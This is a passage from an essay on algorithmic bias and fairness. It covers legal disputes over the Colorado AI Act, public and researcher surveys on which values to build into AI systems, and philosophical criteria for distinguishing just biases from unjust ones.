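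The details were still unsettled in the fall. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses would get the final rules only shortly before they took effect, and asked for at least twelve more months. Crenshaw counted meaningful human review among the obligations with the greatest impact. The hospital's doctors, a form of human review, corrected very little of the bias. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave January 1 as the starting date and noted that California's rules on automated decisions begin the same day.

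### Federal orders and the European approach

In April 2025 President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. A president can't repeal a statute by executive order, so what Congress had prohibited remained illegal, even if the government was less likely to pursue it.

Another order, in July 2025, called for federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It told developers not to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. One of its examples of what to avoid was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Gemini had.

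The truthfulness requirement would rule out Gemini's false pictures on grounds that nearly everyone accepts. The neutrality requirement is harder to apply. A rule against deliberate judgments makes designers answerable only for the values they choose, so it would not cover the inherited preferences for "freedom" or "love" that Christian and colleagues found in reward models. But it might cover a developer who noticed such a preference and changed it for moral reasons.

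European Union privacy law gives special protection to data about ethnicity, religion or health. This protection can prevent developers from checking whether a system treats groups differently. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough, and they had to delete the sensitive data once they had corrected the bias.

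### Ignoring group membership or correcting for it

The US government's case against Colorado is the clearest official statement of the opposite view. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the state's 2024 act violated the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, which requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, explain that the department objected both to the duty to prevent disparate impact, which it said compelled developers to discriminate, and to the exception for diversity, which it said permitted them to. According to the complaint, which the law firm Proskauer quotes, developers can prevent unequal outcomes only by using traits such as race and sex when they build a model.

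There are serious reasons to want systems that ignore group membership, although much of the department's announcement is political rhetoric about "woke DEI ideology". An applicant can reasonably ask to be judged on her own record, not on statistics about people who share her race. Designers who correct for past injustice also have to estimate how large it was, and the study of assault and robbery arrests shows how easily they could get even its direction wrong. The power to adjust results by group is easy to misuse, because people with bad motives can also call their adjustments corrections. Leaving race out is a simple rule that an outsider with access to the system can verify.

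The first argument for correction is that this rule guarantees little. The health-care program left race out and still required Black patients to be sicker than white patients to qualify. COMPAS left sex out, which made its ratings less accurate and harsher on women than the evidence supported. Among defendants rated high risk in Broward County, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of the women. A judge who meant to detain only defendants whose risk was above 50%, and who read the rating the same way for both sexes, would detain women whose risk was below that threshold. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it.

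In the Justice Department's announcement, an official claimed that laws like Colorado's force AI models "to produce false results". That is true of some corrections, including Gemini's, but not of others. Equal opportunity can reduce errors when the records miss many of one group's successes, and a hospital that wants to find sick patients gets more accurate results by predicting illness than by predicting expense. The objection is therefore partly factual, and whether it holds can differ between systems.

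The disagreement is partly about the stage at which group membership matters. A developer can use it to test a finished model, to choose between possible models, or to decide what happens to an individual. Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know patients' race to discover the bias, and they compared targets partly by how many Black patients each model would select. But none of their models used a patient's race to calculate a score. Someone who objects only to decisions based on race could accept everything they did. The complaint against Colorado is broader because it challenges the use of such traits in building a model as well as in running it.

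The two approaches conflict most directly over the use of race or ethnicity to correct a system. European law, in its 2024 form, allowed developers to collect data on ethnicity to correct a high-risk system, while the US government argued that a state may not impose a duty that leads developers to use race for a similar purpose. That argument rests on the Equal Protection Clause, which restrains governments, not private companies, so it would not by itself stop a manufacturer from changing its target voluntarily, as the maker of the health-care program began to do. It is less clear whether a state could require that change. The new target applies to every patient in the same way, but a state that required it because of its effect on Black patients would be acting for a reason that involves race.

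## Surveys of researchers and the public on which values to build in

Colorado's legislators and the US Justice Department disagreed about whether developers should correct a program's unequal effects on different groups. Designers who face the same question could ask the people their programs will affect, or at least find out how much their own priorities differ from other people's.

### What researchers value

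In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied how researchers recommend their work to one another. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers, including Dotan, read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every sentence that presented a property as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights, added other values as they found them, and ended with 59.

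Performance appeared in 96 of the 100 papers, generalization in 89, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. About two-thirds didn't mention any need in society that the work might serve, and 98 didn't mention possible harm.

Pairs of readers agreed on 87% of their judgments about sentences, but most values are absent from most sentences, which makes agreement easy. Their agreement about which values a paper contained was 0.45 on a scale that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect. They agreed much better on which values were most common overall, and so few papers mentioned harm that this finding depends little on interpretation. Birhane and colleagues also conclude that researchers define the leading values in ways that concentrate power, which is harder to establish. The share of papers with ties to companies nearly doubled between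 the two periods, to 79%, but an efficient method can also help a small laboratory compete with a large one.

Researchers use these values to choose between designs, so the values influence which inductive biases stay in use. If researchers choose designs for their accuracy, and accuracy predicts fairness as poorly as it did in the face recognition experiments, the fairness of those designs will depend largely on chance.

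Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They labeled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, then searched the rest using word lists. Computer vision abstracts stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, much as expected from the earlier results. These findings only partly confirm those results, because Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic methods and found that such methods favor values that are easy to spot, and because abstracts are a poor place to look for discussion of harm.

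Researchers who don't write about harm may still worry about it. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). When asked for their single biggest worry, 4.5% named bias, fewer than half as many as named malicious use. But when asked directly whether regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, almost all agreed. People can care about something without putting it first, so either result alone would be misleading. Only about 5% of the researchers invited completed the survey, and they may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

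In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick the five most important of 12 values. The 175 AI practitioners chose fairness more often than a representative sample of 743 Americans, who put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. Liberals gave fairness a higher priority than others did, but people who reported experiences of discrimination did not. A company that replaced its engineers' priorities with the public's might therefore pay less attention to fairness, although the practitioners rated the values as less important overall than the public did.

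### Which criterion people choose

A designer who knows that someone values fairness still has to choose which fairness criterion to use. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to infer the criterion from people's judgments of particular cases. They recruited 100 online workers to judge predictions of crime and another 100 to judge predictions of skin cancer. Each test showed ten imaginary people, with their race, sex and true outcome, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory.

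After each answer, a program used Bayes's rule to update the probability that the participant was following each of four criteria, then used those probabilities to choose the next test. Each criterion started at 25%. If an answer is twice as probable from someone who follows demographic parity as from someone who follows any of the other three, four such answers raise the probability of demographic parity to 16/19, or 84%. Srivastava and colleagues counted a participant as matched to a criterion when its probability was above 80%, and no one had to take more than 20 tests.

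Demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in each group, matched the views of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. Srivastava and colleagues had expected most people to want equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

Demographic parity may have matched the most participants because it is the easiest criterion to see, since one can check it by counting predictions without looking at actual outcomes. To test this, Srivastava and colleagues ran another version that showed participants the disparities already calculated. Demographic parity then matched 17 of 20 participants in the crime scenario but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario, which is less than half, although the researchers describe a majority in both.

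The method also had its own inductive bias, since its model class contained only four criteria. These did not include equal false positive rates, which ProPublica emphasized in its criticism of COMPAS. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced demographic parity with other criteria, including equal false positive rates, they couldn't confidently match most participants to any criterion. So the experiment never compared demographic parity directly with equal false positive rates.

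Other experiments have found preferences for different fairness criteria. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, cite one in which people preferred equal false positive rates for bail decisions, and another in which they preferred equal true and false positive rates for predictions of child maltreatment. For loans, people preferred decisions that took account of each applicant's payback rate. These differences could come from the type of decision, how researchers asked the question, or both.

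Srivastava and colleagues also asked people to choose among three algorithms that traded accuracy against equality:

| Algorithm | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 99% | 94% |
| 2 | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

People gave more weight to overall accuracy when the algorithm screened for skin cancer than when it predicted how bad someone's flu would be. This doesn't show indifference to women. The third algorithm, which is perfectly equal, is worse for women than the first. A person who cared only about women would choose the second, which is less accurate overall than the first and less equal than the third.

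### Correcting for past discrimination

Lima and colleagues asked Americans about almost the same issue that divided Colorado and the Justice Department. In two experiments with 1,193 participants, they described a program that helped companies choose whom to interview or helped courts decide on bail. Some participants read that the program treated everyone alike regardless of group. Others read that, among people with similar qualifications or criminal records, it favored members of historically marginalized groups, and others that it favored members of historically privileged ones. The rest read nothing about groups.

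People of all political views liked the program that treated everyone alike, and most rejected the one that favored the privileged. They disagreed about the one that favored the marginalized. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported that program more. In bail decisions, politics made no significant difference to opinions of the program, but participants who weren't White rated it higher than White participants did. These differences were modest, since the interaction between a participant's politics or race and the type of program accounted for only 2% or 3% of the variation in ratings.

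Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to beliefs about who is marginalized. Their descriptions named no groups, so participants had to supply their own, and in the hiring study liberals were more likely to mention racial minorities, women and people with low incomes. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions had been systematically unjust had no significant effect on their ratings. This suggests that if the disagreement is about facts, briefly stating them isn't enough to resolve it.

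The wording also leaves out the case where the records measure merit incorrectly. The phrase "similar qualifications" may lead participants to assume that the records are accurate, so a correction looks like a preference for one of two equal candidates. Someone who opposes that preference might still accept a correction that makes up for faulty records.

People who condemn discrimination in general may tolerate it when avoiding it makes decisions less accurate. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 Americans about programs for prison sentencing, mortgages, health insurance and hiring. Some participants chose among four combinations of bias and inaccuracy, ranging from a program that strongly favored brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favored nobody but was highly inaccurate. Between 68% and 80% chose one of the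 two more accurate and more biased options, and the share was highest for prison sentencing.

That doesn't show that most Americans would accept racial bias in sentencing. Bosri and colleagues wrote "favors" because a harsher word might have pushed people towards the socially acceptable answer, and brunettes have no history of oppression that would make the choice uncomfortable. Participants' comments also show that many thought unfair results were inaccurate, so some who chose accuracy may have believed they were choosing fairness. Their priorities also depended on what they had to give up. In hiring, 76% preferred less bias even if that made it easier to find out whose sensitive data had trained the program.

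Surveys of the people most likely to suffer from a program's mistakes would be especially useful, but the evidence is limited. Bosri and colleagues found that members of minority groups considered automated sentencing less acceptable than other participants did. The difference was barely statistically significant, and they made about two dozen such comparisons, so roughly one would look significant by chance.

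Most of this research comes from the United States. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports a preliminary survey in Bangladesh, mainly of university students. Their judgments depended on the harm they perceived, the user's identity and how open the system was. Because the sample was mostly students, it can't establish how Bangladeshis differ from Americans.

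### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers can also let the public propose the values. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) invited 1,002 American adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company's tools couldn't track it. It also left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive suggestions, which left 275 statements.

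To keep a large faction from outvoting a small one, they sorted voters into groups with similar opinions and scored each statement s by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

They needed only two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. If group A has two-thirds of the voters, and 95% of A and 40% of B support a rule, then about 77% of all voters support it, but its score is 0.38, below the cut-off of roughly 0.72. A rule that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes.

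The formula protects only minorities that vote together on many subjects. Suppose people with a certain disability make up 3% of each group, and all of them reject a rule that everyone else accepts. The rule scores 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, and passes easily. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) therefore describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

In this case the public considered the interests of people with disabilities and included a chatbot's accessibility to them in its rules, a point that Anthropic's own published rules did not emphasize. About half of the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped, and the public's set put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality.

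Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in which document they used. The two performed about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. Another test measured whether the models relied on stereotypes when a question didn't include enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability.

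However, its answers to opinion polls resembled Americans' answers slightly less than the other model's did, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to take sides more often. If so, the model was behaving as the public had asked, since people who aren't impartial themselves can still want a chatbot to be. But nobody directly measured how well the models followed their rules, and *C3AI* (2025) likewise notes that researchers had yet to investigate whether such models follow particular principles.

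For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge example answers instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. All participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average, and least often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

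The average could hide a dissatisfied minority. An average of 80% could mean that everyone agreed with the Model Spec 80% of the time, or that four-fifths of people agreed 90% of the time and the rest only 40%. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It also concedes that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec, which may have raised the agreement.

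Researchers and a language model turned the remaining differences into proposed amendments, and OpenAI decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models are allowed to write political content for a broad audience. Despite considerable support for allowing more tailored political content, it refused because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. The amendments changed a document, and OpenAI, unlike Huang and colleagues, didn't compare models trained with and without the public's input.

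### What agreement can establish

People can endorse the same value but mean different things by it. In their survey, Jakesch and colleagues described a fair AI system as one that "treats all people equally", works equally well for everyone and doesn't reinforce biases. The health-care program treated patients with equal predicted costs equally, but it worked less well for Black patients. Someone who wanted to leave it alone and someone who wanted to correct it could both have ticked "fairness". *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) adds that the survey recorded people's choices but revealed little of the reasoning behind them, which a designer would need to predict their views on a new case.

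Even a well-worded survey of everyone would establish only what people think. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that researchers who study lay judgments present their work as descriptive while assuming that people are good judges of fairness, whose opinions can serve as the "ground truth" for choosing a criterion. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, argue that the most appropriate criterion is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. But a county that followed the choices in Bosri and colleagues' survey would have given some defendants an advantage because of their hair color. Jakesch and colleagues more carefully say that opinion research can inform ethical reasoning but can't replace it.

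Another reason to consult the public is legitimacy. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles that "are widely held to be fair", without having to identify the true moral theory. Gabriel suggests doing this through a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. People who dislike the outcome may still accept it, as voters accept losing an election, so a decision can be legitimate even if it is morally mistaken.

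This is a good answer when several policies are reasonable, for example on how readily a chatbot should discuss politics. It is less persuasive to someone the majority's rule seriously wrongs, which is why democracies usually prevent an ordinary vote from overriding some rights.

A consultation also confers more legitimacy when its participants have more power. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, all participants could propose rules and vote, and the votes largely determined the result, although the researchers chose the cut-off and merged and reworded the statements. OpenAI's participants couldn't vote on the amendments, and the company didn't check the final proposals with them. Its refusal to allow tailored political content may well have been right, since people who judge one answer at a time are unlikely to think about what millions of them could do to an election. But OpenAI has to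 justify that refusal with its own reasons, because many of the people it consulted wanted something else.

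## Criteria proposed for telling just biases from unjust ones

A company that overrules the people it consulted has to explain why its own preference is better, and its explanation will reflect some point of view. If every point of view is biased, it isn't obvious how anyone can criticize a preference for being biased. The philosopher Louise Antony called this problem the "bias paradox" in a 1993 essay.

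Feminist scholars showed that the dominance of men in history, biology and other fields had distorted those fields' findings. Many of these scholars also rejected the ideal of impartial knowledge, because everyone sees the world from a particular position. But if partiality is unavoidable, they have to explain what was wrong with the men's. *Feminist Epistemology*, an encyclopedia article, notes that critics have also accused the norms of objectivity of male bias, although this accusation seems to assume that objectivity matters. According to *The bias paradox*, the problem arises for any theory of knowledge that gives up absolute objectivity. It also arises in machine learning, where Mitchell showed that every learner needs a bias, so a critic who says only that a program is biased hasn't yet identified a fault in it.

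### Antony's answer

In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) argues that whether a bias is good or bad depends on the environment in which people use it. A magician may delight an audience with a biased coin, but betting with it against people who think it is fair would be cheating.

People generalize in a similar way. Children who hear that "Rosie is a carrot-eater" are more likely to expect others to eat carrots than children who hear that she eats carrots whenever she can. Adults agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction do. This habit is usually harmless and keeps people away from ticks, but it also leads some to judge a whole religion by a few violent members.

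In Antony's view, cognitive biases are good when they help people get things right. Biases of interest don't help with this, because wanting something to be true has no bearing on whether it is. For this reason, she thinks tobacco companies shouldn't finance research on smoking. Her remedy is to involve people whose interests differ, so that no group with a common interest controls the inquiry.

This account fits machine learning well. An engineer could train the same logistic regression, with the same penalty for complexity, on the decisions of a fair committee and on those of the panel at St George's. The inductive bias would be identical, but only the second model would learn to mark down people with non-European names.

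However, even for Antony, whether a bias leads to the truth can't be the whole standard, because she thinks injustice has made some harmful generalizations true. For example, it is probably true that most women value family over career. Someone who offers this to explain why elite universities have so few women scientists suggests that women are simply like that, and draws attention away from the conditions that force women, but not men, to choose between the two. Recognizing that injustice has shaped an environment already requires a standard of justice, which successful predictions can't supply.

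Scheman (2013), replying to Antony, argues that our beliefs should be likely to be true, and adds that a wide range of other people should be able to accept them rationally. People can have good reasons to distrust even a well-founded belief, as the villagers did when the boy who cried wolf finally saw one. Similarly, applicants from a group that a medical school had marked down for years might reasonably distrust a new program even if it judged them correctly.

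### Accurate generalizations that may still wrong people

Basu's *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* describes a waiter called Spencer who believes that the Black diner in his section will tip less than the white diners. He cites studies that found such a difference on average and says he bears nobody ill will. Basu thinks his belief alone still wrongs the diner.

Suppose 40% of the Black diners and 30% of the white diners at Spencer's restaurant leave small tips. Most diners in both groups still tip decently, so the averages don't justify a confident belief that this diner will leave a small tip. But Spencer would be accurate if he believed only that she is somewhat more likely to leave one than a white diner is. Basu asks whether he can still wrong her if he believes only that and has made no mistake.

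Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if it doesn't affect how they are treated, though many philosophers would say that only actions wrong people. In Basu's example, a security guard, Jake, believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen the purse she is carrying. He despises his employer, so he lets her pass exactly as he would if he thought the purse was hers. Basu thinks Jada still has a complaint, because people care what others believe about them. Other philosophers think the wrong lies in how such beliefs form, for example through hatred or unreliable stereotypes. Basu accepts that this explains most real cases, but not Spencer's if his description of himself is accurate.

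Another common argument is that beliefs can't violate moral duties because people don't choose them. Basu points to philosophers who reply that we control our beliefs by responding to evidence, or that duties don't require such control.

Basu asks readers to grant that Spencer seems to do something wrong, so the argument won't persuade anyone who lacks that intuition. Designers of a hiring program don't need to settle whether beliefs alone can wrong people. The program's scores affect who gets a job, so even someone who thinks only actions can wrong people can ask whether an accurate score leads to wrongful treatment.

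*Beyond accuracy* (Munton, 2019) identifies a non-moral fault in such generalizations, which is that people can be mistaken about the circumstances to which an accurate statistic applies. Suppose 30% of a department's students with young children leave without a degree, compared with 10% of the others, mainly because the university has no nursery. If the university opens one and the department wrongly applies the old, accurate figures to the new situation, it will reject parents who would have finished.

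In a later paper, *Lost in (Modal) Space*, Munton (2023) argues that closely matching beliefs to the evidence can help people learn how things are while making it harder to learn how they could be. This can justify ignoring some statistics about groups. For example, a department that always rejected parents because of such statistics might never find out what difference a nursery would make.

Munton's explanation covers many cases, and engineers can test for part of the problem by checking whether a model still works when conditions change. The explanation applies less well if the university never opens a nursery. A program could then keep predicting accurately that parents will leave, without relying on a false assumption about why they do. The university would still be rejecting people because of an obstacle it could remove, and the objection to that is mainly moral.

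Another explanation, like Rudner's argument, starts from the seriousness of mistakes. *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (2020) argues that people shouldn't accept a generalization about someone when their evidence is too weak given the harm a mistake would do. It adds that relying on such generalizations exposes members of the group to a disproportionate share of the mistakes. Suppose 20 strangers each guess a woman's job from her race, and each guess has a 90% chance of being right. Each stranger may think a 10% chance of error is acceptable, but the woman is exposed to all 20 guesses, and if they are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one is wrong.

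The Prindle Institute discusses a judge who assumed that a Black lawyer was a defendant. The assumption would have been just as insulting even if most Black people who entered that courtroom were defendants. Basu argues that moral considerations can change how people ought to respond to evidence. On this view, a program that makes the same kind of inference about a group thousands of times may need stronger evidence than a person who makes it once.

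Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, explain why accuracy can't settle such cases. If the only goal in assessing a claim is to find out whether it is true, only signs of truth are relevant. So anyone who thinks moral values are also relevant must be assessing it for some further goal. Critics of an accurate hiring program therefore need to say what else it should achieve.

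### Five ways to draw the line

Value demarcation is the task of telling legitimate influences of non-epistemic values from illegitimate ones. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* divides the proposed criteria into five families, according to what makes an influence legitimate: the value itself, its consequences, the role it plays, its fit with standards that others expect, or the social system around it.

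Two cases show how much depends on the choice. In one, a company trains a hiring program on its records of past employees and requires it to satisfy equal opportunity, so that good candidates from every group have the same chance of acceptance. In the other, a company trains a chatbot only on text by people with degrees. These are the likely verdicts:

| What the verdict depends on | Equal opportunity in hiring | Text by graduates only |
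|---|---|---|
| The value itself | Passes if the value is fairness | Passes if the value is civility, fails if it is privilege |
| Measured performance | May fail on the company's records | Passes on tests of polished prose |
| The value's role | Passes if values only weigh the errors | Fails as evidence about who writes well |
| Expected standards | Passes if the company tells applicants | Fails if the company calls the text "high quality" |
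| The social system | Passes if outsiders can challenge it | Does worse, because it excludes likely critics |

The first kind of criterion is a list of good and bad values, as in calls for fair, transparent, feminist or anti-racist machine learning. But one design can express several values. The chatbot's makers might say they wanted civility, while critics would say the makers were favoring the privileged. The US Justice Department might not call the hiring constraint fair, given its objections to Colorado's law. People also rank values differently, and the philosophers Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt doubt that public debate will ever produce a ranking that everyone supports equally.

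Engineers more often look at consequences, and usually allow any value that doesn't reduce measured performance. But the measurements can be faulty. If the company's records list many of one group's successes as failures, the constraint can reduce true errors while increasing recorded ones. The constraint would then fail this criterion because of the faulty records it was meant to correct for. The text filter could wrongly pass if the company tested its chatbot only on writing like the text the filter had kept. A broader criterion that included harm to people might reverse both results, but someone would have to decide which harms to count.

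Douglas instead distinguishes biases by the role values play in them, arguing that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not replace evidence. So the hiring company may adopt the constraint because it thinks overlooking good candidates from a neglected group is especially bad, but it must not conclude that its records are wrong just because it would like them to be. The program is the same in both cases, so an outsider inspecting it couldn't tell which reason the company had.

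Elizabeth Anderson's version is that values must not drive an inquiry to a predetermined conclusion. The company would violate this if it cited its chatbot's good prose as evidence that graduates write best, because its text filter excluded everyone else's writing. But if the company only wants to sell a chatbot and makes no claim about writers, it is hard to say which conclusion it has predetermined.

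Research on bisphenol A, a chemical that mimics estrogen, illustrates the idea behind expected standards. Some industry studies used a strain of rat that is especially insensitive to estrogen. In some of these studies, the researchers also gave certain rats a drug known to act like estrogen and found no effect, which should have warned them that the strain was unsuitable. They didn't mention this in their publications. Readers naturally assumed that the rats could react to estrogen-like chemicals, so they got a false impression of bisphenol A's safety.

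A company that describes its training text as "high quality" misleads people if it selected for writers with degrees. It could fix this by changing the label and keeping the filter. Openness is useful, but it wouldn't help the people whose writing the company excludes. A profession can also faithfully follow unjust standards.

The last kind of criterion applies to the whole community, which Longino says should have channels for criticism, shared standards, a willingness to respond to criticism, and equality of intellectual authority. Under these conditions, people with different values are likely to catch one another's biases. The filter does badly by this criterion because it gives less influence to the people most likely to notice that a chatbot misunderstands them. But the criterion is a test of the organization more than of the bias, so whether a hiring constraint is legitimate could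 depend on whether the company answers its critics.

### Adequacy for a purpose

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* argues that choosing among these families requires a higher standard, and proposes "contextual adequacy". A good criterion should lead to systems that serve their purpose in the setting where people use them. The idea comes from the philosopher Wendy Parker's account of scientific models. A purpose defines a problem, and a model solves it only if it suits the part of the world it represents, its users, the available methods, and the background circumstances. For instance, an accurate explanation can still fail because its users can't follow it.

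One example is a tool that scores the sentiment of job applicants' résumés. It labels "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and "I am interested in a software development role" as neutral. It might detect sentiment accurately and still be a poor way to choose staff, especially if some applicants come from cultures that discourage boasting.

This test gives the most sensible result for the text filter, which might be adequate for a program that helps people write journal articles but inadequate for a helpline whose callers speak a dialect. It also leads the hiring company to ask the right questions, such as whether its records show who did well and how managers will use the scores.

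However, the test depends on the purpose. The St George's program was adequate for imitating the selection panel. The paper accepts that people should sometimes reject a purpose outright, citing chatbots that act out violent and illegal sexual scenes, but it doesn't say how to identify such purposes in general. It also prefers the researcher Ben Green's "substantive algorithmic fairness" to purely statistical approaches, because his approach aims to promote social justice in practice. A company whose purpose was to cut costs would rank the approaches differently. The test is good at finding designs that don't serve their purpose, but deciding whether the purpose is just requires another standard.

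Waters and Honenberger, who define bias as a violation of a relevant symmetry, suggest three reasons to reject a bias. It may represent something inaccurately, distribute resources unfairly, or violate a valid ideal of reasoning or procedure. A single bias can do more than one of these. In their example, a food charity promises to rank requests by need and then by distance, but always puts some neighborhoods last. The charity has broken its own rule and may also be treating those neighborhoods unfairly.

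The text filter gives the chatbot an inaccurate picture of how people write. It may also be unfair, since Waters and Honenberger count attention and representation as resources. The hiring constraint is inaccurate only if the records are good enough, but it could violate a procedural ideal if the company had promised to ignore group membership. These complaints need different remedies. More varied text would make the chatbot's picture more accurate, but it wouldn't release the company from its promise.

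Waters and Honenberger list the evidence to look for, but they take the meaning of "unfair" from elsewhere. Their list doesn't settle each case in one step, and they even allow that an unfair inequality may be acceptable if the system benefits the worst-off people and no fairer system is feasible.

### Doubts about demarcation

Perhaps no complete set of criteria exists. De Melo-Martín (2024), in *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*, notes that some philosophers propose an open-ended list instead. People working on a case would decide which principles apply and add new ones as needed. An open-ended list suits the two examples, since the accuracy of past records matters most for the hiring program and the variety of language matters most for the chatbot.

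An open-ended list of criteria is easy to abuse, because a company that may choose its criterion can defend almost any bias. If a list has five criteria, and each independently has a 50% chance of approving any given bias, about 97% of biases will pass at least one. To prevent this, the company would have to choose its criterion before it knew the results, or let someone else choose.

Silva (2022), in *Beyond Value Sovereignty*, thinks the problem is the search for universal criteria itself. A criterion that applies to every audience and situation has to be so general that it gives little guidance in any of them. For example, people can all accept "treat like cases alike" and still disagree about which cases are alike.

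De Melo-Martín separates four worries about values in science and argues that only two of them call for a line between legitimate and illegitimate influences. These are that values can distort results and that scientists can impose their values on people who had no say. Neither worry depends on which values are involved, since even a commitment to equality can distort a study or be forced on people who disagree.

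She thinks the other two worries add nothing. If the public has good reason to distrust research, that is because someone has distorted it or imposed values on it. As for objectionable values, plainly racist ones tend to produce bad research, and a proper democratic procedure would exclude them. The remaining cases are ordinary disagreements between values that people can reasonably hold.

De Melo-Martín's example is a dispute over water in the Klamath Basin, in the western United States. In 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service called for an end to irrigation from a lake to protect two endangered species of fish, which would have cost farmers a great deal. The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, found no sound scientific basis for the recommended water levels. The two bodies weighed the risks to fish and farmers differently. If both used sound methods and paid proper attention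 to the people affected, de Melo-Martín argues, it doesn't help to call either one's values illegitimate, and people have to decide how much the fish and the farms matter.

On this view, the main fault of the text filter may be that a company chose it for millions of users without asking them. If users had approved it in a fair consultation, opponents could still call the decision wrong, but not illegitimate.

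That is little help to someone seriously wronged by a fair vote. De Melo-Martín answers that democracies can limit their own procedures in advance, but this works only if a majority agrees to the right limits. She also says that societies have other ways to become more just. For an applicant rejected by a hiring program because of her race, the most important of these is probably the law. But legislators also need some standard for deciding which biases to forbid.

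### The regress

A standard for sorting just biases from unjust ones is itself a preference among biases, so it seems to need the same kind of justification as the biases it sorts. Suppose someone rejects the text filter because it excludes likely critics. A defender who judges the filter by measured performance can ask why excluding critics should count against it. Any answer will appeal to a further standard, which the defender can also question.

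Agreed examples alone can't settle which standard to use. Suppose everyone agrees that the St George's program was unjust and that the digit reader's assumption about pen strokes was not. A list of good values and a requirement to answer critics can both fit these judgments and still lead to different conclusions about the text filter. More agreed examples would rule out some standards, but others would remain. This is the same underdetermination that arises when different rules for admitting students fit the same examples.

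Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a standard is correct when it fits the moral facts, and the regress shows only that people may be unable to prove they have found those facts. Antony's answer to the bias paradox is similar, but it appeals to truth about the world rather than moral truth. Moral realism also explains how a whole society could have been wrong about slavery.

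But realism doesn't give a designer a way to check a standard. LeCun and colleagues could count the zip codes their network misread, but anyone counting a program's injustices must first decide what is unjust. Realists often treat careful moral judgments as evidence, much as scientists treat observations. However, the selectors at St George's may also have thought their judgments were careful.

Another reply is to stop looking for a starting point that needs no support. The philosopher Nelson Goodman suggested in 1955 that people justify rules of inference and particular inferences by adjusting each to fit the other. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and called the result "reflective equilibrium". A department might begin with the principle that no one should lose a place because of something they didn't choose. Then it notices that a fire service may rightly reject people who can't lift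 heavy weights, even if they were born with weak muscles, so it amends the principle to allow for traits that the work requires. The amended principle may in turn lead the department to question a preference for well-known schools that had always seemed harmless.

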